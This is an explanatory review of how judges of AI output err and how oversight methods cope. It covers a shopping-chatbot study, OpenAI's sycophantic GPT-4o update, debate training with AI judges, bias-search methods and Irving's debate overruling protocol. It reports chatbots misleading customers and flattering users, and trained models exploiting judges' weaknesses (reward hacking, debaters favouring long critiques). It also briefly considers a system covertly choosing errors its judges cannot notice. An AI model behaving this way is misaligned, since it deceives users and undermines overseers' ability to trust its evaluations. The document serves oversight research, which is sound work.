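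Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied ratings that people give before they know the outcome. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers, with another AI model playing both customer and judge. When they trained a chatbot on ratings from the end of the conversation, satisfaction rose but the simulated customers increasingly made bad purchases. For comparison, they trained a second chatbot on ratings given after the customers saw a simulated outcome of the purchase.

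They then tested both chatbots on 200 people. Each participant had to ask the chatbot which products met a given requirement, such as a certain television resolution. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
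|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that had collected only the first ratings would have thought the two chatbots were about equally good. The second ratings showed the difference because a product either met the requirement or did not. For a safety argument, a simulated outcome could be trusted only if the simulation was right about the point in dispute.

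### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT, which had a very large number of users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. On 28 April, OpenAI began to restore the previous version.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' preference for agreeable responses probably made this worse. An earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had focused too much on short-term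 feedback.

Before the release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its staff had discussed the risk and were researching related problems. Managers gave the favourable measurements more weight than a few people's impressions and released the update.

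Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems such as deception as possible reasons to block a release. It committed to doing this even when the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' impressions. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and let volunteers try some models before release.

OpenAI had not tested for this bias, although researchers had already described sycophancy and people's preference for agreeable answers. A longer list of tests would probably have caught it. The user trial could not, because the users who approved of the model presumably shared the preference that helped cause the problem. The testers' impressions turned out to be right, but OpenAI does not report how often testers feel uneasy about models that turn out to be fine. A company would need to know that before deciding how much weight to give testers'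 unease.

### Debate training with AI judges

A judge who hears objections may be harder to exploit. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind, but only with AI judges. They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train one of Google's Gemini models to solve competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker Gemini model, which did not change during training, judged the solutions. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only for measurement.

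In the ordinary version, the judge read a solution and decided whether its final answer was right. The judge's approval kept rising during training, but the share of correct solutions peaked at 72.6% and then fell. Averaging eight of the judge's verdicts on each solution did not remove the systematic errors that the model learned to exploit.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic who tried to persuade the judge that the solution was wrong. If the solver's reward was *r*, the critic's was 1 − *r*. Accuracy now peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level as training continued. Training directly on the right answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed

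(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. The stability matters more than the extra two points. Without an answer key, developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they don't know when to stop training.

Debate also gave the model a new way to exploit the judge. In early runs, the critic won almost every time because the judge favoured long critiques. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words, though this made subtle errors harder to explain. They expect debaters to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. This problem was easy to notice, and the preference for length was already well known. A bias that didn't so obviously favour one side would be harder to spot.

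A weaker judge was easier to exploit, but letting the solver reply to the critic made up for much of the weakness. The paper also mentions a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy improved but the critic learned to exploit the judge. That experiment used easier problems, which the model could mostly solve before training.

Critics help only some judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), AI judges assessed programs and logic puzzles with and without a critic. The study did not train the models on the verdicts. In three of five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge, the critic lowered the share of wrong answers the judge approved by 7.3 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, it made no clear difference because the critic was no better than the judge at recognising mistakes and the judge tended to repeat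 the critic's claims without checking them.

Elasky and colleagues argue that wrongly approving an answer does more harm in training than wrongly rejecting one. Approval teaches the system that the flawed reasoning was acceptable, while rejection only withholds a reward. If they are right, a company that trains on its judges' judgements should worry more about lenient judges than about equally inaccurate strict ones.

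None of this shows how debate training would work with human judges. People may have different weaknesses from a judge model in the same family as the debaters. The tasks also had verifiable answers, unlike much of what people want from AI. In a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton give the example of a company that wants its code to be easy to maintain as well as to pass its tests. Kenton and colleagues accept that without a clear answer to check against, a judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive reasoning from sound reasoning.

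### When does a small error stay small?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how accurately a developer must understand human behaviour to infer people's values from it. The developer starts with a model of how people act, typically that they choose better options more often but sometimes make mistakes, and then looks for the values that make a person's observed actions most likely. If the person has an undocumented bias, the model is wrong, and the inferred values may be too.

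Their first result is that, for any set of observed actions in a problem with a continuous range of choices, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, but whose values the developer gets badly wrong. The squared error in the inferred values can exceed half the largest possible squared error. The researchers prove this by imagining a person who departs from the model on exactly the actions the developer observes. This is unlikely to happen by chance, but it may be more likely when a trained system decides what the judges see.

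Their second result is more reassuring, but it needs an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make them switch to vanilla. The assumption must hold for both the real person and the model. Then

expected squared error in the values ≤ (2 / *c*) × *D*,

where *D* is the average difference between the person's real behaviour and the model's predictions, and *c* measures how sharply a person's choices distinguish one set of values from another. If the developer halves *D*, the limit on the error also halves. In simulations of short-sighted and overconfident people, and in a moon-landing game with data from ten human players, the researchers found that small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred values. They also give a simple navigation problem in which the assumption fails.

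To benefit from this, the developer has to reduce *D* by learning more about how people behave. Chan, Critch and Dragan's *Human irrationality* (2021) suggests that this knowledge matters more than whether people are rational. In its simulations, treating every person as roughly rational did much more damage than the irrationality itself. A developer who knew the type of bias could allow for it, and some biases even made people's values easier to infer. If nobody has documented the bias, the developer can't allow for it and keeps using the wrong model.

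The reassuring result also covers only the inferred values, not what happens when a system pursues them. Hong and colleagues note that some environments greatly magnify small errors in the values, so nobody can limit the damage without knowing where the system will operate.

Large errors in a few ratings can do more harm than small errors in all of them. In the confident-tone example, no rating is off by more than five points, so the chosen answer is never more than five points worse than the best one available. Suppose instead that the judges rate every answer accurately except for one in 1,000, which is worthless but gets the highest rating. The average error is about 0.1 points, a tenth of that in the first example. But the chance that the highest-rated of n answers is worthless is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 1% for ten answers, 63% for 1,000 and over 99% for 5,000. A bias check that reported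 only the average error would rank these judges above the first group.

### Do judges catch the worst mistakes?

Training would be less dangerous if the judges' rare large errors were mostly about unimportant things. In their safety case sketch, Buhl and colleagues say it is plausible that people make fewer errors where a mistake would be more severe, so that the errors left after training would be inconsequential. They offer this as one hope for extending their argument to high-stakes uses of AI, but say they are far from confident in it.

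There is some reason to expect this. People check more carefully when more is at stake, and a plan to delete a company's records is easier to recognise as bad than a slightly inefficient program. If judges reliably reject severe mistakes, training will also remove those mistakes faster than minor ones.

Severe mistakes are not always easy to notice. One wrong symbol in a program can invalidate a safety experiment, yet be harder to spot than a clumsy paragraph that may do no harm. Many users liked GPT-4o while it was encouraging impulsive behaviour. In the shopping study, the chatbot's false claims could be about the one feature the customer had asked for.

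Even if judges do catch more of the severe mistakes, they may not catch enough. Suppose a system makes 50 minor mistakes for every severe one, and a severe mistake does 1,000 times as much harm. The judges miss 10% of the minor mistakes but only 1% of the severe ones. For every 50 minor mistakes, the harm they miss is then

50 × 10% × 1 = 5 from minor mistakes and 1 × 1% × 1,000 = 10 from severe ones.

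Two-thirds of the undetected harm still comes from severe mistakes, although the judges are ten times better at catching them.

In their main argument, Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error has the worst possible effect, instead of relying on the hopeful assumption. They do this because they have no good way to tell where the judges fail or what those failures would lead to. Assuming the worst is probably too pessimistic for a system that makes honest mistakes, but it is more reasonable for one that is covertly pursuing a harmful goal, because such a system could choose errors that do damage and that the judges can't notice.

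## How can biases that have no name yet be found?

A company can learn a good deal about where its judges go wrong even without a list of biases. It can count all the mistakes they make on questions with known answers, search past verdicts for patterns that nobody proposed, or compare ordinary verdicts with those of a panel that has more time and better tools.

### Counting every mistake

The most direct method is to give judges questions whose answers the company knows and they don't, then count the wrong verdicts, whatever caused them.

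A test like this needs realistic flaws in known places. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five suitable sets of questions on subjects including medicine, mathematics and programming. Each question has a sound or flawed worked solution, and experts have described the errors in most of the flawed ones. A company can show its judges the question and solution without telling them whether the solution is flawed or showing them the experts' descriptions.

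The researchers also measured how well human experts told sound solutions from flawed ones:

| Experts and material | Sound solutions accepted | Flawed solutions accepted | Verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clinician judging medical answers | 92% of 62 | 56% of 160 | 58% |
| Programmers judging short programs | 99% of 316 | 2% of 317 | 98% |

The medical answers came from GPT-4. Clinicians could search online and typically spent about half an hour on each question, yet this clinician accepted more than half of the flawed answers. In signal detection terms, the clinician could partly tell good answers from bad (*d*′ of about 1.26) but leaned heavily towards approval (*c* of about −0.77). A threshold at the midpoint would have made about 74% of the verdicts right. The researchers could detect this lean without a theory of its cause.

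The researchers can't tell the cause from the count alone. They had chosen the questions so that GPT-4 got 80% of them wrong, and at first they did not tell the clinicians. A clinician who expected GPT-4 to be right as often as usual would have accepted too many answers. Because of this selection, the 56% is also weak evidence about ordinary medical questions.

A company can learn more about the cause of judges' mistakes by giving each question to many judges. Careless slips will be scattered across the questions. If 80 out of 100 judges make the same mistake on one question, they probably share either a bias or a gap in their knowledge. The company can then teach the missing fact to a randomly chosen half of a new group. If those judges still make the mistake, ignorance doesn't explain it.

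Judges can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. A judge who rejects a flawed safety analysis because of its clumsy writing may well accept the same flaw in a polished one. On 125 flawed medical answers, a clinician's account of what was wrong matched the reference account only 34% of the time. Some mismatches may not mean the clinician's reason was bad, since an answer can have several faults and the accounts were compared using an AI model, which can make errors.

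### What 300 right answers can show

Suppose the judges make no mistakes at all. If they are wrong on a proportion *p* of questions of this kind, the chance that they answer *n* independent questions without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no mistakes in 300 questions, a company can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. To get the limit down to 0.1%, it would need 3,000 questions without a mistake. A single mistake in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and three mistakes raise it to about 2.6%.

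The questions have to be independent. If a company asks ten questions about each of 30 research papers, and a judge who misunderstands a paper gets all ten wrong, the 300 questions count as only about 30, and the limit is about 10%.

It also applies only to questions of the same kind, chosen in the same way, and it gives little protection against rare, serious errors. If judges give a worthless answer the highest rating once in every 1,000 answers, and rate the rest accurately, they have a 74% chance of rating 300 randomly chosen answers without a mistake.

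Mistakes in the answer key weaken the result further, because judges may make the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key. If the key is wrong on 2% of questions, judges who match it on all 300 may still be wrong up to about 3% of the time.

### Who supplies the answers?

Companies can get an answer key from experts or wait for events to show which answers are right. Recchia and colleagues relied mainly on experts, who often disagreed. Two clinicians answered each medical question, and on 97 of the 319 questions neither chose the answer in the official key. The questions may have been hard, the key may have been wrong, or British and American doctors may follow different practices.

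The researchers left these 97 questions out of their main results, which makes sense because a benchmark needs trustworthy answers. But if both clinicians shared a bias, these are the questions that would reveal it. A company that drops every question its experts get "wrong" will underestimate how often experts make mistakes.

Later events don't depend on what the experts believed, but records of them can be incomplete or biased. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, studied American judges who decide whether defendants should wait for their trial in jail. By law, the decision is supposed to depend on the risk a defendant poses, so later arrests could be used to check it. However, a defendant in jail can't be arrested again, so the records cover only the people whom the judges released. Arrests also depend on the decisions of police officers,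 who may share the judges' biases.

An AI company has a similar problem. It releases only the systems that its reviewers approve, so it may find out that it wrongly approved a system but not that it wrongly rejected one. Wrong approvals matter more for safety, but the company will mostly notice the failures that its staff think to look for, and a bias they share with the reviewers can also affect what they look for.

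### Do the results carry over to questions without answers?

A company that had tested experts only on programs would have expected them to accept about 2% of flawed solutions, but the clinician accepted 56%. Programmers had to support their verdicts with test cases, which quickly expose many bugs, while the clinician had no equally decisive check. The people and the flaws also differed, so we can't attribute the whole gap to this. Still, success in a field where people can check the answer is weak evidence of how well experts judge without such a check.

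Researchers could study whether people make the same kinds of mistake in programming, where answers are easy to check, as in fields where checking is harder. They could randomly choose half of a group of programmers to run the code and let the other half only read arguments about it. The researchers would know the correct answers, so they could identify the readers' mistakes. If these were much the same as the mistakes people make when judging medical answers or research plans, researchers could learn more about judgement in general from programming results. If they were quite different, companies would have less reason to rely on tests in easily checked fields.

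Testing the same people in several fields would also help. If judges who lean towards approval in law also do so in medicine and physics, and by similar amounts, it would be more reasonable to expect the same lean when they judge AI safety. Completed research projects with held-back results offer a closer comparison.

All of this evidence comes from questions that somebody eventually answered. Those questions may be easier than the ones still unanswered, since researchers tend to finish projects that are cheap and give clear results. A company can therefore find support for the assumption that its test results carry over to unanswered questions, but it still has to make that assumption.

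### What do judges see in a face?

Ludwig and Mullainathan searched for patterns in judges' decisions without first guessing what the patterns would be. They had records of 51,751 arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, with a police photograph of each defendant. They trained a neural network to predict from the photograph alone whether the judge would jail the defendant.

Judges jailed about 23% of defendants overall. The rate was 20.4 percentage points higher for the quarter of defendants whose photographs gave the highest predicted chance of jail than for the quarter whose photographs gave the lowest. It differed by only 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes. Known influences such as sex, age, skin colour and attractiveness, together with people's guesses about whom the judge would jail, explained only 22% of the variation in the network's predictions.

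A prediction does not explain what the judges were responding to. The researchers found out as follows:

1. They generated pairs of artificial faces that were as alike as possible but had very different predictions. In one pair, the predicted chance of jail was 13% for one face and 41% for the other.
2. They showed such pairs to 54 people, who guessed which face had the higher prediction and learned whether they were right. Their accuracy rose from little better than chance to 67% after 30 pairs.
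3. They asked these people what the difference was. Nearly 40% mentioned how well groomed the person looked.
4. They had other people rate the real photographs for grooming and checked whether the ratings matched the judges' decisions.
5. They made new pairs that differed in the prediction but not in grooming, and repeated the process. This time, about 22% of people mentioned how heavy or full the face was.

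Judges jailed well-groomed and heavy-faced defendants less often. The jailing rate differed by 5.5 percentage points between the most and least well-groomed quarters of defendants, and by 7 points between the most and least heavy-faced quarters. The researchers set aside about 19,000 cases and did not analyze them until a journal had accepted the paper. The main findings held in those cases too.

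Fifteen staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had mostly not noticed either feature, despite years of experience with judges. When asked what influences judges, the only aspect of appearance they mentioned was race. After looking at photographs, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face. They predicted the judges' decisions about as well as the network did, but apparently used different information, because their guesses and the network's predictions together explained about as much as the sum of what each explained alone.

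The patterns are correlations, so something else about these defendants may have influenced the judges. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers randomly altered artificial faces and asked members of the public whom they would jail. People more often chose the less groomed and less heavy faces, which suggests that appearance itself can affect the decision. But the participants were not judges, and their choices were hypothetical.

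Even with both new features, the researchers could explain only 27% of the variation in the network's predictions, so most of what the network was using still has no name. Repeating the process could reveal more features, but only ones that the photographs contain, that the face generator can vary and that people can put into words. The researchers cite earlier work which found that football results influence judges, and point out that no algorithm could discover this from court records unless somebody had added sports news to them.

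### Searching people's preferences between AI answers

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, did something similar with the human judgements that developers use to train AI systems. They analysed seven collections in which people had chosen between AI answers or, in one case, between Reddit comments. They represented the difference between the two texts in each pair as a list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then broke each difference down into a few recurring features. An AI model described each feature in words, and the researchers discarded descriptions that did not fit new examples. They then estimated how much each feature changed a text's chance of being chosen, after allowing for length.

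Using about four features per pair, Movva and colleagues achieved roughly two-thirds of a much less transparent model's improvement over guessing. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) described an earlier method, which uses an AI model to summarise choices within such pairs as readable principles. Movva and colleagues found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as that method did.

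Some of the preferences were worrying. On LMArena, a website where users vote on chatbots' answers, an answer that refused the user's request was 31 percentage points less likely to win. Many of these requests were harmful, and users usually voted for the answer that complied. The researchers reversed the votes in the 1,000 clearest examples and trained a reward model on the changed data. Its accuracy on a set of safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and its performance on other questions stayed about the same.

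The method can't detect a preference about a feature that never differs within a pair. If both answers in every pair are equally confident, for example, the data can't show how people respond to confidence. The method also can't detect a tendency to approve too much, because people had to choose one answer from each pair and could not reject both.

A more serious limitation for safety arguments is that the researchers left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding. They did so partly because their numerical representation of a text probably does not capture whether the text is correct. They could therefore discover that people like headings and bullet points, but probably not that people overlook a certain kind of gap in an argument, which matters more when the judges are reviewing research.

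### Testing the patterns that a search finds

More recent work adds ways to check such discoveries. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a program that searched a benchmark of human preferences and picked out length, formatting and apologetic refusals without being told to look for them. All three were already known biases. A company could measure how good a search is by counting how many known biases it finds. If the search found eight out of ten biases that the company knew to be present, it would probably find some unknown ones too. It would probably find a smaller share of those, because biases that are easy to find tend to become known first.

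In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) study reward models rather than people. An AI model looks at two answers and suggests what earned one of them the higher score. The researchers test each suggestion by rewriting the answers, adding that feature to the lower-scoring one and removing it from the higher-scoring one. If the suggestion is right, the lower score should rise and the higher one should fall.

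Even after He and colleagues had trained the AI model on the results of earlier tests, both scores moved as predicted for only 38% to 48% of the suggestions, depending on the models involved. Some of the other suggestions may have failed because the rewriting was poor, but a company should not assume that a pattern influences its judges just because the description sounds convincing.

Reward models can score thousands of rewritten answers cheaply. To test people for the same patterns, a company would need to run an ordinary invariance test for each one, with hundreds of judges if the effect is small. It could use the reward model search to decide which tests are worth the money.

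### Asking a better-equipped panel

Searches of past verdicts can show what judges respond to, but not what they would have decided under better conditions. To find out, a company could give the same material to a second panel with as much time and support as it can provide. Suppose its ordinary reviewers spend two hours on each safety analysis. The panel might spend two weeks, consult specialists, inspect the raw data and repeat some of the experiments. Where the two disagree, the ordinary reviewers may have a bias that the panel's extra resources removed.

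The panel is expensive, so the company has to choose analyses carefully. If the reviewers and the panel disagree on 2% of analyses, a random sample of 200 will contain only about four disagreements, too few to show a pattern. The company could instead train one model to predict the reviewers' verdicts and another to predict the panel's, then look for analyses on which the predictions differ. It could also alter an analysis step by step until the predictions differed, much as Ludwig and Mullainathan altered faces. If one in five of 200 analyses chosen this way produced a real disagreement, the company would have 40 to compare. It would still need the random sample to estimate how common disagreement is.

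*FindTheFlaws* gives a small example of such a comparison. The reference answer to each medical question combined the official key with the opinions of two clinicians, so the 56% in the table is how often a single clinician accepted an answer that was wrong by this combined standard.

Another result from the medical questions suggests that extra information can also change verdicts. From question 150 onwards, the researchers told the clinicians that GPT-4 did badly on these questions. The clinician who answered every question then chose the official answer 57.6% of the time, up from 45.6%, while the other clinicians hardly changed. This is only a hint that the first clinician had been trusting GPT-4 too much, because the comparison was not randomised and the warning came with a different batch of questions.

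### Biases that both groups share

When two groups have the same bias, comparing them won't reveal it. For a yes-or-no question,

disagreement = reviewers' error rate + panel's error rate − 2 × the rate at which both are wrong.

Suppose the reviewers are wrong on 20% of analyses, the panel is wrong on 12%, and both are wrong on 10%. The reviewers alone are wrong on 10% and the panel alone on 2%, so the two groups disagree on 12%. A company that treated the panel as always right would conclude that its reviewers were wrong 12% of the time, when the true figure is 20%. If it then trained the reviewers until they always agreed with the panel, it would find no disagreement, although both groups would still be wrong on 12% of analyses.

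Searching for disagreements does not help with this, because it misses every case in which both groups are wrong. For the programming questions in *FindTheFlaws*, for example, two programmers checked each solution, and a university lecturer with a doctorate reviewed the 32 cases in which they disagreed with each other or with the original label. The lecturer did not review the hundreds of cases in which everyone agreed. The risk of missing a shared error was small here, because the researchers had also run tests on the flawed programs. A company that sent only disputed safety analyses to its senior reviewers would have no such tests to catch the errors everyone missed.

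More time does not always reduce a bias. The freelancers who spent about 20 minutes researching each AI answer became more confident in the wrong ones, and a panel that researched for two weeks might too. Better resources mainly help with mistakes that come from haste or missing information, and may do little about a belief that everyone in the field learned from the same teachers.

Even unlimited resources would not solve the whole problem. The idealised debate in the safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues still relies on simulated human judges, so it will give the wrong answer on any claim that people reliably misjudge even after hearing everything anyone could say about it.

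A company can make shared biases less likely by choosing panel members who differ from the reviewers in more than time and equipment. It might include people from other fields, or researchers whose careers are built on breaking safety methods. Agreement from such a panel is stronger evidence that the reviewers are right than agreement from their close colleagues. If the panel disagrees, the company has to work out who is right, because the outsiders may have misunderstood the subject.

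### When is a pattern a bias?

Somebody must still decide whether each of these discoveries is a bias, which depends on whether the judges were wrong to respond as they did. Movva and colleagues found that in one collection, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win. People seem to have been rejecting irrelevant advice, which is good judgement, because the researchers read the examples and found that sustainability had little to do with the questions. Hostility to environmentalism is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the people who made the choices described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn to mark down sustainability where it does matter.

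Ludwig and Mullainathan asked whether judges were right to use faces, in the narrow sense that faces might indicate risk. If judges used faces only for this reason, the network's predictions would have to be nearly twice as strongly related to later arrests as they were among the people released. The relationship could be stronger among the people in jail, whose behaviour nobody could observe, but it would have to be almost five times as strong to make up the difference. The researchers tentatively concluded that the judges were making a mistake, which they could do only because they had some information about outcomes. Someone who thinks a face should never count against a defendant would object to its use however well it predicted arrests.

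A company can use the same reasoning if it has some questions with known answers. Suppose a search finds that reviewers approve a safety method 15 percentage points more often when it is presented with striking pictures of a model's internal workings, but that among completed projects with known results, methods presented this way worked only 4 points more often. Reviewers who judged every method correctly would show a gap of 4 points, so these reviewers seem to give the pictures too much weight. This conclusion applies to new methods only if pictures are about as informative for them as they were for the completed projects.

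Without known answers, somebody has to decide how much the pictures should count. He and colleagues faced this choice when they looked for biases in reward models, and kept the features that seemed unrelated to an answer's real quality. In their corrected training examples, they also treated the answer that people had originally preferred as the better one. If those people shared the reward model's bias, the correction could leave it in place.

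Safety researchers are best able to judge whether such pictures are good evidence, but they may like the pictures for the same reasons the reviewers do. The company could ask several groups to decide which features should matter before it tells them what the search found, so that nobody is defending their own past verdicts. Outsiders would be less likely to share the field's habits, but they might dismiss a feature whose importance they didn't understand. Someone who saw only the figure for sustainability, and not the questions, could easily have mistaken good judgement for prejudice.

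## Can oversight work despite biases nobody has identified?

No search is likely to find every bias, and people may disagree about the ones it finds. Some researchers have therefore looked for oversight methods that still work when judges are sometimes wrong and nobody knows which of their judgments are wrong. One design lets a debater overrule some of the judge's answers. Others pool several people's verdicts or limit the harm a mistake can do.

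### Letting a debater overrule the judge

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, starts from the assumption that judges are wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from a distribution μ. Two AI debaters argue over a statement. Alice tries to show that it is true, and Bob tries to show that it is false. They break it into smaller questions, and a human judge answers the ones at the bottom. Irving adds two rules:

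- Bob chooses a set of questions. If the debate reaches one of them, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any other.
- The chosen questions may make up at most a fraction ε of μ.

Suppose a statement wins if more than half the answers to 100 equally common questions support it. The judges are wrong on at most ten of these questions, so Bob may overrule ten answers.

| Statement | Correct answers that support it | Judges' answers that support it | Left after Bob overrules ten | Result |
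|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, and the judges make ten mistakes in its favour | 50 | 60 | 50 | Alice loses |
| True, and the judges make no mistakes | 58 | 58 | 48 | Alice loses |
| True, and the judges make ten mistakes against it | 71 | 61 | 51 | Alice wins |

Without the new rules, Alice would win all three debates, including the one about the false statement. The new rules make her lose that debate, even though nobody has identified the bias or the mistakes it caused. But she also loses the debate about a true statement with narrow support, because Bob may replace right answers as well as wrong ones.

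In this example, Bob can overrule any ten supporting answers. In a real debate, some answers matter more than others, so Bob would look for the changes that damage Alice's case most. Irving says that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument for the statement survives every set of changes Bob is allowed to make. A false statement that wins only through the judges' errors fails this test, because Bob could correct those errors.

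### A stored copy of the debater

Bob's set of questions has to cover everything a judge could conceivably face, so writing it down is impractical. But if Bob could choose as the debate went along, Bob could overrule every answer that helped Alice, and nobody could check the limit. Irving's solution is to save a copy of Bob, named Cliff, once Bob has seen the statement but before the debate begins. The procedure is then:

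1. The company draws questions at random from μ and asks Cliff whether to overrule the judge on each. If ε is 1%, Cliff should say yes to about 100 or fewer out of 10,000.
2. The debate starts. Whenever it reaches a question for the judge, the company asks Cliff about that question too.
3. If Cliff says yes, Bob supplies the answer. Otherwise the judge's answer stands.
4. The company returns Cliff to the saved state after every question, so that Cliff's decisions can't depend on how the debate is going.

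Both debaters can predict what Cliff will do and plan their arguments accordingly. The check in step 1 only counts how often Cliff overrules the judge, so it doesn't require an answer key. It shows that Bob has kept to the limit, but not that the judges' real error rate is below it.

Irving describes several unsolved problems. Cliff has to work out in advance which questions will matter, and that could be very hard. Building Cliff up gradually during the debate might help, but different branches of the argument can lead to the same question, so Bob's allowance can't simply be divided between them. Real debaters also have limited computing power. If the judges' mistakes follow a pattern too complicated for Bob to describe, Bob may be unable to correct them.

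A month later, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) described a protocol in which one debater breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The protocol is meant to stop debaters from winning with arguments whose flaws neither side can feasibly find. It addresses the debaters' limits rather than the judge's biases, and Irving's post had left open whether such work could be combined with the overruling rule.

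As with any limit of this kind, an ε that holds for ordinary questions may not hold for the ones that trained debaters choose.

### How large should the allowance be?

In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could verify ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known answers. Irving gave two replies.

One was that a company can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for example on larger teams with more expertise and time. If it also knows μ, which is hard to determine, it can compare these answers with the ordinary judges' answers and learn something about ε. This is the same method as the better-equipped panel, and it still misses errors that both groups share.

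The other option was to set ε as high as useful work allows. The company would raise Bob's allowance until the debates stopped producing progress, then lower it a little. Irving conceded that this "isn't amazing". Suppose useful work stops at 3% and the company settles on 2.5%. If the judges are wrong on 2% of questions, the allowance covers their errors. If they are wrong on 5%, it may not, and the company would see no difference between the two cases. This is still better than no protection, and it is the most the company can get while still doing useful work.

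Roger Dearnaley, another commenter, wanted a more detailed theory of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or being manipulated, and manipulation pushes their mistakes in a particular direction. A single limit doesn't account for these differences, so it can be used even when nobody understands the errors, but the allowance has to be large enough for errors in the most damaging places.

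### Would true claims still win?

Dai also doubted that many true statements could survive Bob's changes. He compared the judge to an oracle that can determine whether any computer program will eventually stop. A debate about one program depends on the oracle's answers for a tiny fraction of all possible programs. Bob can overrule all of those answers and stay within the limit, so Alice loses unless she can prove her case without the oracle. Dai wasn't sure how far the comparison applied to human judges, and Irving's reply did not address it.

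The objection does seem to apply to specialised research questions. Suppose μ consists of 100,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob may overrule 1,000 of them. If the case for a monitoring method depends on 40 specialised questions, Bob can overrule all 40 using only 4% of his allowance, and Alice will lose however good the evidence is.

The company could instead define μ as the questions that come up in debates about this one method. Bob could then overrule only 1% of those, and a well-supported claim might survive. But the company would have to assume that judges are wrong on at most 1% of those questions. A bias in favour of monitoring methods would make that assumption false, even if the judges were very accurate about everything else.

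Rejecting a true claim is fairly safe if the company responds by doing nothing. But the company may be tempted to reduce Bob's allowance until the claims it favours start to win.

Simpler restrictions on debaters may also help against biases that nobody has identified. Kenton and colleagues introduced a word limit to counter a known preference for long critiques, but short critiques probably leave less room for other kinds of manipulation too. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* reports that adding rounds of debate reduced debaters' exploitation of weaknesses in AI judges, in experiments on programming, puzzles and formal mathematics. Neither restriction provides the kind of guarantee Irving wanted.

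### Do several judges do better than one?

If judges have different biases, a jury may be right even when some of its members are wrong. Carro and colleagues tested this with 507 people, using debates about ten developments in science and technology. In one debate, two AI systems argued over whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only funded research and then given up. About half of the participants began with a mistaken general belief about their topic, for instance that supersonic aircraft do not exist.

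| Procedure | Number of decisions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person reads a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person questions a single AI adviser | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Three people vote after a debate | 72 | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Three people vote, weighted by confidence | 72 | 45.8% | 65.3% |

People who read a debate were more likely to correct a wrong answer than to abandon a right one. Of the 54 who were wrong beforehand, 19 switched to the right answer, while four of the 38 who were right switched to the wrong one. But with 92 people the margin of error is about ten points either way, so their final accuracy may have been no better than guessing.

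The adviser had to argue for the wrong answer in about half the sessions, as in the COVID-19 experiment, so these results don't show that debate beats an adviser that gives its own best answer. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published test with human judges and a leading AI model in which an oversight method had beaten such an adviser.

The gain from voting is smaller than the table suggests. Carro and colleagues formed the groups of three afterwards, from people who had read the same debate, and most of the improvement came from the debate itself. In an overlapping sample, individuals were right 61.3% of the time after a debate. If three such people made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about

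0.613² × (3 − 2 × 0.613) ≈ 67%

of the time. The actual figure of 62.5% is lower, but with only 72 groups the difference could be chance.

The groups in which most members began with the mistaken general belief were right 19.4% of the time before the debate and 44.4% after it, even with the weighted vote. The other groups reached 86.1%. A company without an answer key could not tell which kind of group it had.

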